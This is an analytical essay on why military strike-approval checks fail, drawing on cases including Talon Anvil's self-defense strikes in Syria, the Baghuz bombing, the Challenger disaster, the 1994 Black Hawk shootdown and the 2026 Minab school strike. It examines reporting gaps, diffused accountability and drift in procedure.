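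By late 2018, about 80 percent of the strikes the task force called in were labelled self-defense, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. Margulies (2023) concludes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that some American units relied too heavily on self-defense claims and so sidestepped limits set by senior commanders and civilian officials.

The label changed both sides of the approval formula by removing most of the people who might have objected and making anyone who still objected responsible for allied soldiers who were supposedly about to die. That responsibility is real in the example of the truck. But according to a former Air Force intelligence officer who worked on hundreds of the cell's missions, in 2016 the cell killed three unarmed men with canvas bags in an olive grove near Manbij, nowhere near the fighting. It is hard to see what harm a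 delay would have done in that case.

The same officer said that when analysts in the United States watching the drone video didn't see the weapon that would justify a strike, the operators pressed them to look again. If an analyst still didn't see it, the operators asked for another analyst. Refusal therefore does little to prevent a strike. If each analyst independently has, say, a 20 percent chance of seeing a weapon that isn't there, an operator who can ask three of them has a 49 percent chance that at least one will report a weapon.

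A strict rule can produce a similar result if people are determined to get a strike approved. In 2015 American planners prepared an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, for the Dutch air force to carry out. The Dutch accepted only targets with an expected civilian toll of zero. The planners changed the weapons until their model gave an estimate of zero, even though there were apartment buildings nearby. The strike set off the factory's explosives, and the military's own investigation found that as many as 70 civilians may have died. The planners may well have believed their final estimate, but revising an estimate until it passes makes it a less reliable measure of the danger than the first one.

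Several current and former senior Special Operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes by the strike cell. One former member of the task force said the vast majority of Talon Anvil's strikes killed only enemy fighters, though he also thought the operators were biased towards hitting. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who saw the classified data, said the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year the cell operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Some of that increase must reflect the move into cities such as Raqqa, so the increase alone can't measure the effect of the self-defense claims.

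### Why wrongful approvals go uncounted

A wrongful approval looks like a success until someone proves otherwise, but a delay is obvious at once because aircraft are burning fuel, troops on the ground are still asking for the strike, and everyone in the room knows who hasn't signed.

In January 2017 the coalition bombed a house in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul that it had identified as a headquarters for foreign fighters. It had planned the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties. The bombs killed 16 civilians and left untouched a nearby house that ISIS fighters did use. Officials rejected reports of civilian deaths after watching 82 seconds of video and seeing no dead civilians. The official record showed nothing wrong with the strike until September 2020, when officials acknowledged the deaths after years of inquiries by the New York Times.

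Azmat Khan, the reporter who investigated that strike, used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties, out of at least 2,866. They covered September 2014 to January 2018. Officials judged 216 of the reports credible. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and only one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Across all the files, investigators visited the site of a strike only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. In many cases the unit that carried out a strike also assessed it.

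The law allows some harm to bystanders, so a civilian death doesn't by itself make an approval wrongful. The clearest wrongful approvals are those in which the military mistook civilians for the enemy. The Pentagon attributed 4 percent of the cases in its files to misidentification, while Khan and her colleagues found it was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents they investigated on the ground. Those sites weren't a random sample, but one would expect a gap in that direction when the assessors mostly have the same aerial video that misled the approver.

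Khan also found that misidentification at the sites she visited was just as frequent in strikes planned long in advance as in urgent ones. More time wouldn't have been enough to prevent those errors, which is a problem for the argument about haste. A lack of consequences could still have contributed, because it applied to both kinds of strike.

RAND described much the same system from the inside, at the Pentagon's request. For 2019, the Pentagon counted 22 civilian deaths from coalition action in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated 465 to 1,113, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). At the height of the campaign, fairly junior officers processed hundreds of casualty reports a day with little training and little guidance on how hard to look. In Raqqa, officials were supposed to investigate if a strike had more likely than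 not killed a civilian, but in practice they wanted a "smoking gun". They acknowledged 178 deaths in the battle, while outside groups have identified 744 victims. The units involved often never learned what an assessment had found.

RAND contrasts this with the Pentagon's effective systems for tracking its successes and failures against enemy forces, which feed directly back into planning. Austin, then defense secretary, promised a permanent centre on protecting civilians in 2022, but the Pentagon has since cut its civilian-harm staff.

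Exposure did not reliably bring punishment either. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the military mistook an aid worker for an ISIS fighter. The strike became one of the most closely examined errors of its kind, but *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reported that nobody involved faced disciplinary action. A Central Command spokesman told the New York Times that the military does not consider an honest mistake, made with the best available information, a reason in itself for discipline. This position is partly reasonable, since people who expect punishment for every error will hide their errors. But it leaves *F* close to zero for an approver who acts in good faith, while the pressure for speed remains.

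### The Baghuz strike and the people who reported it

On 18 March 2019, near the Syrian town of Baghuz, an American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd beside a river and then two 2,000-pound bombs on people fleeing the blast. The task force that ran Talon Anvil had called in the attack and logged it as self-defense. About 70 people were killed, according to an initial damage assessment. The New York Times reported that a high-definition drone had been filming the same spot for an operations centre in Qatar. Three people who viewed the footage said it showed two or three armed men near a crowd and nothing that resembled combat. The officers in Qatar didn't know a strike was coming.

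Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer there, ordered the crews to keep their video and reported a possible war crime to his superiors. By his account, they opened no investigation, and his supervisor refused to discuss it. An officer at the Air Force's criminal investigation branch told him that agents would probably not investigate, because they usually took such cases only when media attention or public outcry was likely. Korsak then went to the Pentagon's inspector general and, two years after the strike, to the Senate, writing that he was putting himself "at great risk of military retaliation".

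Gene Tate, an evaluator in the inspector general's office, worked on the complaint, and his team called it "extremely credible". The office's eventual report on civilian casualties didn't mention Baghuz. Tate says that he criticized his superiors' inaction and that they forced him out in October 2020 and had security escort him from the building. A spokeswoman disputed his account and said the office had alerted Central Command soon after the first complaint.

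The Army's inquiry reached very different conclusions. General Michael Garrett and a committee of 20 people examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. According to U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), ISIS had launched a successful counterattack, the allied Syrian forces had asked for help, and the American ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Garrett found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. He faulted the military for missed deadlines and poor reporting, but found no evidence of deliberate concealment and agreed with an earlier finding that Korsak's complaint was unsubstantiated. He concluded that four civilians were killed and 15 wounded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes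 with no disciplinary action*. VOA also reported that nobody was disciplined.

Garrett's inquiry deserves weight because he had classified evidence that reporters lacked. But the Army released only a summary, which doesn't explain how it dealt with the high-definition footage. Human Rights Watch criticized the lack of information from witnesses and an "overly elastic definition of combatants". That definition matters a great deal because Central Command had earlier said that, of the 80 people the bombs killed, 16 were fighters, four were civilians, and the status of the other 60 was unclear.

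If Garrett is right, Baghuz is a poor example of an officer approving a strike despite doubts, because the ground commander had none. It is better evidence of what happens after a strike, since even Garrett's summary describes an incident that the military hadn't closed after three years and had never included in its reports to Congress. The two accounts are also compatible on the important point that the man who approved the strike relied on other people's incorrect assurances.

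### When layers of approval weaken each other

Adding reviewers seems an obvious way to catch more bad files. If three reviewers work independently and each misses 20 percent of bad files, only 0.8 percent get past all three.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about whether more guards make nuclear sites safer, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan explained why such calculations can mislead. Backups can share a weakness, so that one fault defeats them all. People who know others are on duty may do less themselves. An organization that feels well protected may also take bigger risks.

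The second effect, which Sagan calls social shirking, can cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. If each of the three reviewers relaxes because of the other two and misses 60 percent of bad files, 21.6 percent get through, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade involved both shirking and a shared weakness. Each office assumed that another had validated the target, and the later checks used a database containing the same wrong coordinates.

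Layers of approval also spread the blame. Suppose the penalties for a wrongful approval and a delay are equal, but five people have signed and would share the penalty for an error. Each faces only a fifth of *F*, while anyone who blocks the strike bears *R* alone. The threshold for each of them drops from 50 percent to 17 percent. A former high-level official in the ISIS campaign said the procedures gave the people involved a "psychological veneer": "We did the process. We did what we needed to do."

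Lewis described something close to Sagan's third effect. He said the military used its precise weapons to make attacks it might not have made before, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

More reviewers can still help if one of them knows something the others don't. In March 2016 the coalition was vetting a suspected chemical-weapons plant in the Yabisat district of Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target, but military officials decided they were only passing through and would be gone at night. A representative of the US Agency for International Development argued that the families probably lived there, because parents in a war zone wouldn't let their children stray far. The officials overruled her, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family who had gathered for dinner.

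This was a planned strike with weeks of surveillance and several levels of vetting. The extra reviewer found the error, so social shirking can't explain the outcome. She had the evidence and the time but lacked the authority to stop the strike.

### Documented punishment and felt pressure

The ISIS campaign provides several detailed accounts of people who objected, before a strike or after one.

| Who objected | What they did | What followed |
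|---|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence officer | Reported civilian deaths from Talon Anvil strikes several times | He saw no sign of any action |
| Drone video analysts | Didn't see the weapons that operators wanted them to report | Operators asked for a different analyst |
| Development agency representative | Warned that families lived at the Yabisat target | Military officials overruled her |
| Dean Korsak | Pressed for an investigation of Baghuz | He feared retaliation, but no account says that he suffered any |
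| Gene Tate | Criticized his office's handling of Baghuz | He says he was forced out, and the office disputes his account |

None of these accounts describes the military punishing anyone for refusing to approve a target. Only Tate is known to have lost a job, and his case concerned an investigation after the strike. At least some people could refuse. Some pilots declined to drop bombs on questionable targets in crowded areas, some members of Talon Anvil refused to take part in certain strikes, and commanders in Qatar at times denied the task force permission. In one Mosul strike, operators called off the weapon twice because civilians had entered the frame.

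Sources mostly describe a different kind of pressure. Delta operators felt responsible for protecting allied troops and keeping the offensive moving, and thought the safeguards held them back. Those who objected learned that speaking up changed little. In Gaza, similarly, an Israeli officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets but didn't describe a penalty for failing to supply them. Felt pressure can still lower the threshold, because *R* depends on what approvers expect to happen to them and to others. But such pressure is much harder to verify, and an officer explaining a bad strike has a reason to exaggerate it.

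The evidence on *F* is firmer because it includes the military's own files as well as recollections, but it isn't uniform. A senior official said that Talon Anvil operators who showed poor judgment were removed, but added that such cases were rare. Even a mild penalty for delay would be enough to tip a doubtful case toward approval when approvers almost never face consequences for approving the wrong target.

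## How shortcuts become accepted procedure

People can skip a check for so long that they stop noticing, unlike an officer who approves a doubtful target to avoid trouble and knows that the check was poor. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because no disaster has followed. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

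### Five years of damaged seals

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and the design allowed for no damage to them. In 1981 a shuttle came back with a damaged ring. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) calls the response to that flight the critical decision. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, judged the damage acceptable and believed they had found and fixed the cause. Tests also indicated that a second ring would hold if the first one failed. The next flight showed no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgment.

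The same steps then repeated for years. A flight came back with damage, engineers studied it, an official review accepted the risk, and the next shuttle returned safely. The accepted damage became part of the baseline for judging later flights, so engineers and reviewers now compared each new case with recent experience instead of the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, said this baseline stretched like an elastic waistband.

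The clearest warning came in January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. Hot gas had eroded the first ring and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. The engineers reasoned that they had seen such erosion before, that the second ring was undamaged, and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. They therefore put off collecting data on how cold affected the rings, but the cold returned a year later.

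By then 24 shuttle flights had ended safely, which was weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than it must have seemed. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38 percent.

### Schedule pressure and structural secrecy

NASA had won approval for the shuttle by persuading Congress that it would fly often and largely pay for itself. The budget assumed a launch rate that the agency never reached, and every delay put it further behind. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls the result a "culture of production". In her account, managers always halted flights for a problem that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not hold up the schedule to fully analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A targeting cell under similar pressure would presumably still stop a strike on a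 marked hospital, but might approve one on a house that was probably the right target.

The other main cause Vaughan identifies is "structural secrecy", meaning that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. Before each launch, the risk assessment went through four levels of review, where specialists from other fields were supposed to challenge it. One of these meetings drew 150 people. But the reviewers depended on the original engineers for their information. At each level they fixed the flaws they found and passed up a better-supported version of the same conclusion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds that presentations got shorter on the way up, so senior managers saw less of the problem, and that requiring everyone's signature left no individual accountable.

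On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call about the forecast of severe cold. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted that limit. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove that it was unsafe, without the temperature data that nobody had thought urgent to collect.

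Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Four of its managers excluded the engineers and reversed the recommendation. When NASA's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. The engineers who still objected didn't know that people at the other sites had been preparing to cancel the launch.

News reports after the Challenger accident blamed managers for breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan concluded from the archives, which include over 9,000 pages of interviews, that the managers had largely followed the rules. The presidential commission on the accident was harsher and thought NASA had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time". The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because people who keep getting away with a risk may sincerely believe it is small.

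In 2003, after 87 more missions, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* to another defect it had come to accept, insulating foam that broke off and hit the craft during launch. The investigation board explained both accidents in Vaughan's terms, but this is not fully independent support for her theory, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006). Her 1996 book's prediction of another accident is stronger evidence.

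### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. An Air Force radar plane was responsible for controlling both the fighters and the helicopters.

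Scott Snook, an Army officer and himself a victim of friendly fire, explained the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* through "practical drift", which Princeton University Press, its publisher, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other coalition aircraft entered. Army helicopter crews had got used to going in earlier, and they kept using an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. These habits did no harm as long as the helicopters and fighters had little to do with each other.

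That day's flying orders gave no details of the Black Hawk helicopters' flight, and the radar plane's controller didn't tell the F-15 pilots about it, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*. The pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were ahead of them and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. On Snook's account, each group's habits made sense locally, but each group expected the others to be following the written rules.

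A targeting cell could fail in the same way. Suppose the manual requires two independent sources for each target, but the people who vet targets have been accepting one for months. A lawyer who has read the manual assumes each target has two and focuses on the expected civilian harm. Nobody has lied to the lawyer, and the file may look complete.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offers a more general model, in which work moves inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third can cause an accident. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the first boundary, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures push it towards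 the third.

Work can drift toward shortcuts without anyone choosing it. People constantly make small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures on them favour changes that save money or effort. A safety campaign can counter the drift, but only while it lasts.

Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. If one check lapses while the others still work, nothing visibly goes wrong, so every layer can decay unnoticed. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in ship design, cargo, scheduling and other areas had each made decisions that looked efficient within their own area, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. That makes the mechanism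 plausible, but a simulation can't show how often real organizations behave this way.

The three accounts overlap, but they differ on what changes and on what an investigator should expect to find in the files.

| Account | What changes | What the files would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | The official standard, through a series of approved exceptions | Formal decisions to accept each new level of risk |
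| Snook | Local practice, while the written rule stays the same | An unchanged rule that people no longer follow |
| Rasmussen | Everyday work in many departments, under pressure to save money and effort | Many reasonable local decisions and no single one that caused the accident |

### False sign-offs in the US Army

The closest military evidence that overload leads to false sign-offs comes from *Lying to Ourselves*, by Wong and Gerras (2015), who both taught at the US Army War College. The paper starts from a 2002 study, which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could complete all their required tasks. Commanders could seldom report that they had fallen short, so many reported full compliance.

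Officers described one nine-man squad in which the smartest soldier took the same online course nine times so that everyone would have a certificate. They said leaders signed forms certifying quarterly counselling sessions that had never taken place, and checked only that the invented dates didn't fall on a weekend. Pentagon staff knew that much of the data they received was wrong, and one admitted having sent in such data himself. Wong and Gerras argue that an officer may feel uneasy about the first false signature, but that after many false signatures, signing no longer feels like a moral choice.

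The habit also existed in combat zones. One officer said that some companies in his battalion shot back at attackers without accurately locating the target or asking permission. Others in the battalion knew and said nothing. "That was the norm," he said, though he added that the area was remote and the risk of collateral damage low. A captain admitted changing the distance in a report on a bomb blast to prevent the evacuation of a lieutenant with a possible brain injury. The captain believed his soldiers would die without a leader.

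Wong and Gerras held discussions with "scores" of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, Pentagon staff and former commanders. They did not draw a random sample, and they don't report how many officers admitted to what. The officers tended to begin with firm denials and usually started making admissions after about 20 minutes, sometimes when the researchers pressed for details. Pressing people can lead them to exaggerate as well as to be honest, but these officers had little reason to invent conduct that their profession condemns.

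How far the findings apply to targeting is less clear. Most of the false reports concerned paperwork that the officers thought pointless, and one officer said that units reported promptly and accurately on matters such as evacuating a wounded soldier. An officer might treat a target file just as seriously. But officers disagreed about what was trivial. Some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

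The study is also weaker evidence of a gradual drift in standards than of overload. Another Army War College study, from 1970, had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army". The problem looked much the same 45 years later, so it may have been chronic. Too many requirements and a ban on admitting failure can produce false signatures without any drift in standards.

### Why a weaker check can look safe

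NASA's engineers could see the damage when they inspected the boosters after a flight, and they still persuaded themselves it was acceptable. Targeting cells seldom get evidence that good. In the war against Islamic State, US investigators almost never visited the site of a strike.

Suppose a cell approves 1,000 strikes a month, 5 percent of them hit the wrong target, and one wrongful strike in 50 ever comes to light. The cell makes 50 mistakes a month and hears of one on average. If it then cuts its checks and the error rate doubles, it makes 100 mistakes a month and hears of two on average. But the number varies by chance, and in about 41 percent of months the cell will hear of one mistake or none, just as it might have before.

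These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Rasmussen's point about industrial safety that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." After a safe landing, NASA at least knew that the shuttle had survived. A targeting cell that hears nothing after a strike can't tell whether the strike went well or killed a family and nobody reported it. Shortcuts could therefore take hold more easily in targeting than at NASA, and they might need less explaining away. The engineers Vaughan studied had to reinterpret warning signs, but a cell that never receives any can carry on as before, which is closer to what Rasmussen described.

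### Drift or orders

Talon Anvil's routine use of self-defense claims is an example of drift in Snook's sense, because the strike cell's practice changed while its written rules stayed the same.

The reported events in Gaza fit less well. By Abraham's account, the army itself dropped individual checks of Lavender's output after the 90 percent sample. An officer who then skipped the check was following the new standard, so calling this "deviance" is misleading. The word can also shift responsibility, because it suggests that many people's habits gradually weakened a sound rule, when somebody with authority may have replaced it.

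*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) contrasts Vaughan's idea with the "amoral calculator", someone who deliberately breaks a safety rule after weighing the advantages and disadvantages. A commander who knowingly accepts more mistaken strikes to gain speed is closer to this model, but changes the rule instead of breaking it and may sincerely believe that the war justifies the change.

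An official decision doesn't rule out normalization, though, since NASA officially approved every flight. The important differences are what the decision-makers believed and how quickly the standard changed. NASA's engineers thought the risk was still small, and their standard loosened over five years. The change in Gaza reportedly came about two weeks into the war, after the shock of the 7 October attack rather than after a long run of strikes without bad consequences.

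A shortcut can also begin with an order and grow through drift. The Washington Post reported that the required number of human sources in Gaza fell from two to one. Soldiers who went ahead with none seem to have departed even from that weaker rule. Something similar may have happened with Lavender. If nobody drew a new sample after officers lowered the threshold, an approval for one level of risk came to cover a higher one, as happened at NASA.

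To tell whether reviewers drifted into shortcuts or were ordered to take them, an investigator would need dated copies of the rules and records of how long each review took. Suppose the average review falls from 30 minutes to five. A new order is the likely cause if the drop comes in the week the order arrives, while drift is more likely if the average falls gradually over six months under unchanged rules and each reviewer's workload stays about the same. If workloads rose, reviewers may have had less time for each file.

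Commanders sometimes write down what their units already do, so it matters whether the rule or the practice came first. If most reviews had taken five minutes for months before a rule allowed five-minute reviews, the rule would have approved an existing shortcut and would be little evidence of what caused it.

Investigators could also compare units to help tell whether a shortcut was ordered or developed through drift. An order should change every unit under it at about the same time, while drift should leave neighbouring units with different habits. The Post reported that vetting in Gaza took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, which might reflect such habits but might also reflect how difficult each target was. Investigators could ask newly arrived analysts what their colleagues taught them in the first week and compare the answers with the manual. They could also look for a chain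 of approved exceptions, each justified by the one before, as Vaughan found at NASA.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test these ideas on a targeting cell that uses AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies them to AI development and describes how oversight weakens when regulators and the industry they supervise become less adversarial. Decision-support systems could make the ideas easier to test in military targeting, because software can record when a reviewer opened a file, which evidence they looked at and when they approved the target, but no army seems to have published such records.

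## The school strike at Minab and the pace of the 2026 Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The evidence points to an American strike, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The building had stopped being part of a naval base about ten years earlier but had stayed on the target list through several reviews. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, and that pace can explain at most why nobody caught the mistake in time.

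### A naval building that became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school's building inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 show a fence between the building and the compound and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The school belonged to a network of more than 30 schools of the same name, set up for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the strike and found that some pupils were children of officers at the base next door and others came from the town.

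An analyst with a recent satellite image and a web browser could probably have worked out that the building was a school. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found coloured walls in satellite images from as early as 2018 and playground markings in images from the months before the strike. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and it appeared in a local business listing.

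Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the school "is an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] base". A United Nations fact-finding mission found no evidence of military use of the school, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The base next door may well have been a lawful target, but that would not make the school one.

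### The missiles and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the staff in Minab decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. Witnesses and Iranian media quoted by Airwars said the first missile struck between 11:16 and 11:20, when many families had not yet arrived. Staff had taken some of the remaining children to the prayer room for safety, and a second missile hit that room.

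Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that neither Israel nor Iran is known to have. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Airwars counts at least two, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three hitting the compound, and AP could not establish how many hit the school itself.

It matters more that somebody had aimed at the building, because a missile that missed the base and hit the school would be a weapon failure and would reveal little about target review. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com, that the UN mission rejected that possibility. In March the New York Times had reported, citing people briefed on the US military's preliminary inquiry, that Central Command officers created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence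 Agency (DIA).

Published death tolls range from the 150s to the 180s. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, but on 9 April the county prosecutor lowered the figure to 156. An Iranian official had said that about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain the correction. Airwars searched for each victim by name in independent sources. CNN's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives the UN mission's count as at least 156, while another outlet gives it as 157.

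| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | – |
| Minab county prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission, September, as CNN reported it | at least 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

The prosecutor's total includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. Airwars' lower figure of 157 is probably the most reliable, because the group has a name for each person. A CNN article in July cited Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, but this doesn't match any of the later counts, and the 168 may be the early total misreported as the number of children.

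### The note from 2019

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried.

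A US official gave AP a slightly different version, in which the analyst had identified the building as a school but the finding didn't spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs. A finding that the building is a school should take it off the target list, whereas a note about new walls is a reason to look again. In both versions, the people who developed the target didn't know what the analyst had found.

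The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, the military also sometimes worked with target data that was 10 or 20 years old.

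Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times without correcting the entry. According to a letter to the defense secretary published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". In American doctrine, staff who validate a target, unlike those who vet it, take the intelligence as correct. If the letter uses the term in this sense, staff could have revalidated the building every year without anyone asking whether the navy was still in it. The reviewers of the 1999 embassy strike in Belgrade also relied on a check that could only confirm the error.

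Reviewers would have asked the right question during vetting, but The Decoder notes that vetting is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Imagery specialists can also compare old and new satellite pictures in detail, but military experts told Semafor they didn't know whether anyone had requested a comparison. Without one, a reviewer with the old file would have had little reason to doubt it (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

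Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the early work on Maven, said the command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA's director had described a similar neglect of databases.

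This neglect is a slow form of production pressure. For years, current operations took priority over maintaining files on countries where no war was under way. This neglect supports the broad argument that institutions cause bad approvals, but not the narrower argument about quotas and minutes per target, because no one was under time pressure to strike Minab in 2019.

### A thousand targets on the first day

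The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the campaign works out to about one every 86 seconds. The Wall Street Journal put the number for the first days at more than 3,000, according to The Decoder. An Airwars analysis cited by AP found that the attackers hit more sites in the opening days than in the same phase of any recent American or Israeli campaign, including Gaza.

The 86-second figure gives an idea of how many files had to be ready on the same morning. It does not measure how long each review took, because many people worked on the list at once and Central Command had reviewed targets beforehand.

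The military planned the strikes with Maven Smart System. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, and The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) puts the total number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

The best evidence that haste mattered comes from CNN. Its sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and then approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the accident. The reporter, Zachary Cohen, repeated these findings in a later article, *US military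 hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Common Dreams, an American news site, adds that three sources described messages to senior officials about the state of the target list. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's summary of CNN's first report.

Few other cases include testimony as direct as that about Minab. People with knowledge of the events named a specific safeguard, said that commanders had overridden it, and gave hurry as the reason. In Belgrade, no witness described a check being skipped to save time, and in Gaza, the officers mostly described a general pressure to produce targets. However, the Minab sources are anonymous, and only two of them discussed the commanders' motive. They may also have had an interest in blaming commanders, since the alternative is to blame the intelligence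 staff who had left the entry uncorrected.

The official who told AP that target developers didn't know about the school doesn't contradict CNN's sources, because someone could see a warning that an entry was old without learning that it was wrong or that there was a school. The warning's effect would depend on how many other entries had it. If ten out of 1,000 did, going ahead without checking those ten would be hard to defend. If 600 did, the commanders would have had to postpone much of the opening attack or accept the risk for all of them, and officers who see the same warning on most files probably stop reading it.

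The approval was not entirely nominal, because a photograph of the pupils would almost certainly have changed the decision. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders learned that their evidence had expired and approved the strikes anyway, so their approval was nominal as a check on whether the file was still accurate.

### How much the pace explains

Rechecking the list would have taken a lot of work, but it was possible. Suppose that comparing a recent image with an old one and searching public sources takes an hour per target. Twenty people working ten-hour days could then check 1,000 targets in five days, or only the 300 oldest entries in a day and a half. The hour is a guess, and skilled image analysts are scarce. But the United States and Israel attacked first, so they had more control over the timetable than an army under attack has.

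The military could have struck the boats, weapons and command posts at the base on the first day and left doubtful buildings for later, since the buildings would still have been in Minab the following week. Commanders could reply that an opening attack depends on surprise. Once the first bombs fall, missile launchers drive away and officers leave their headquarters, so any target held back for another check may be gone the next day. That is a good reason to strike launchers quickly, but a poor reason to hurry with buildings.

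A more serious problem with the argument about haste is that reviewers had already missed the error when they weren't in a hurry. A US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If reviewers in peacetime looked at the entry and saw nothing wrong, another review of the same kind would probably have missed the error too, however long it took. Only a check against new images or the 2019 note would have helped. The warnings about old data called for that kind of check, but the rush reportedly ruled it out.

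The pace of the campaign probably took away the military's last good chance to find the mistake, although it didn't cause the mistake. More time might not have helped, since an analyst with an hour might have noticed the fence and the separate entrance and still concluded that the Guard had only rearranged its base.

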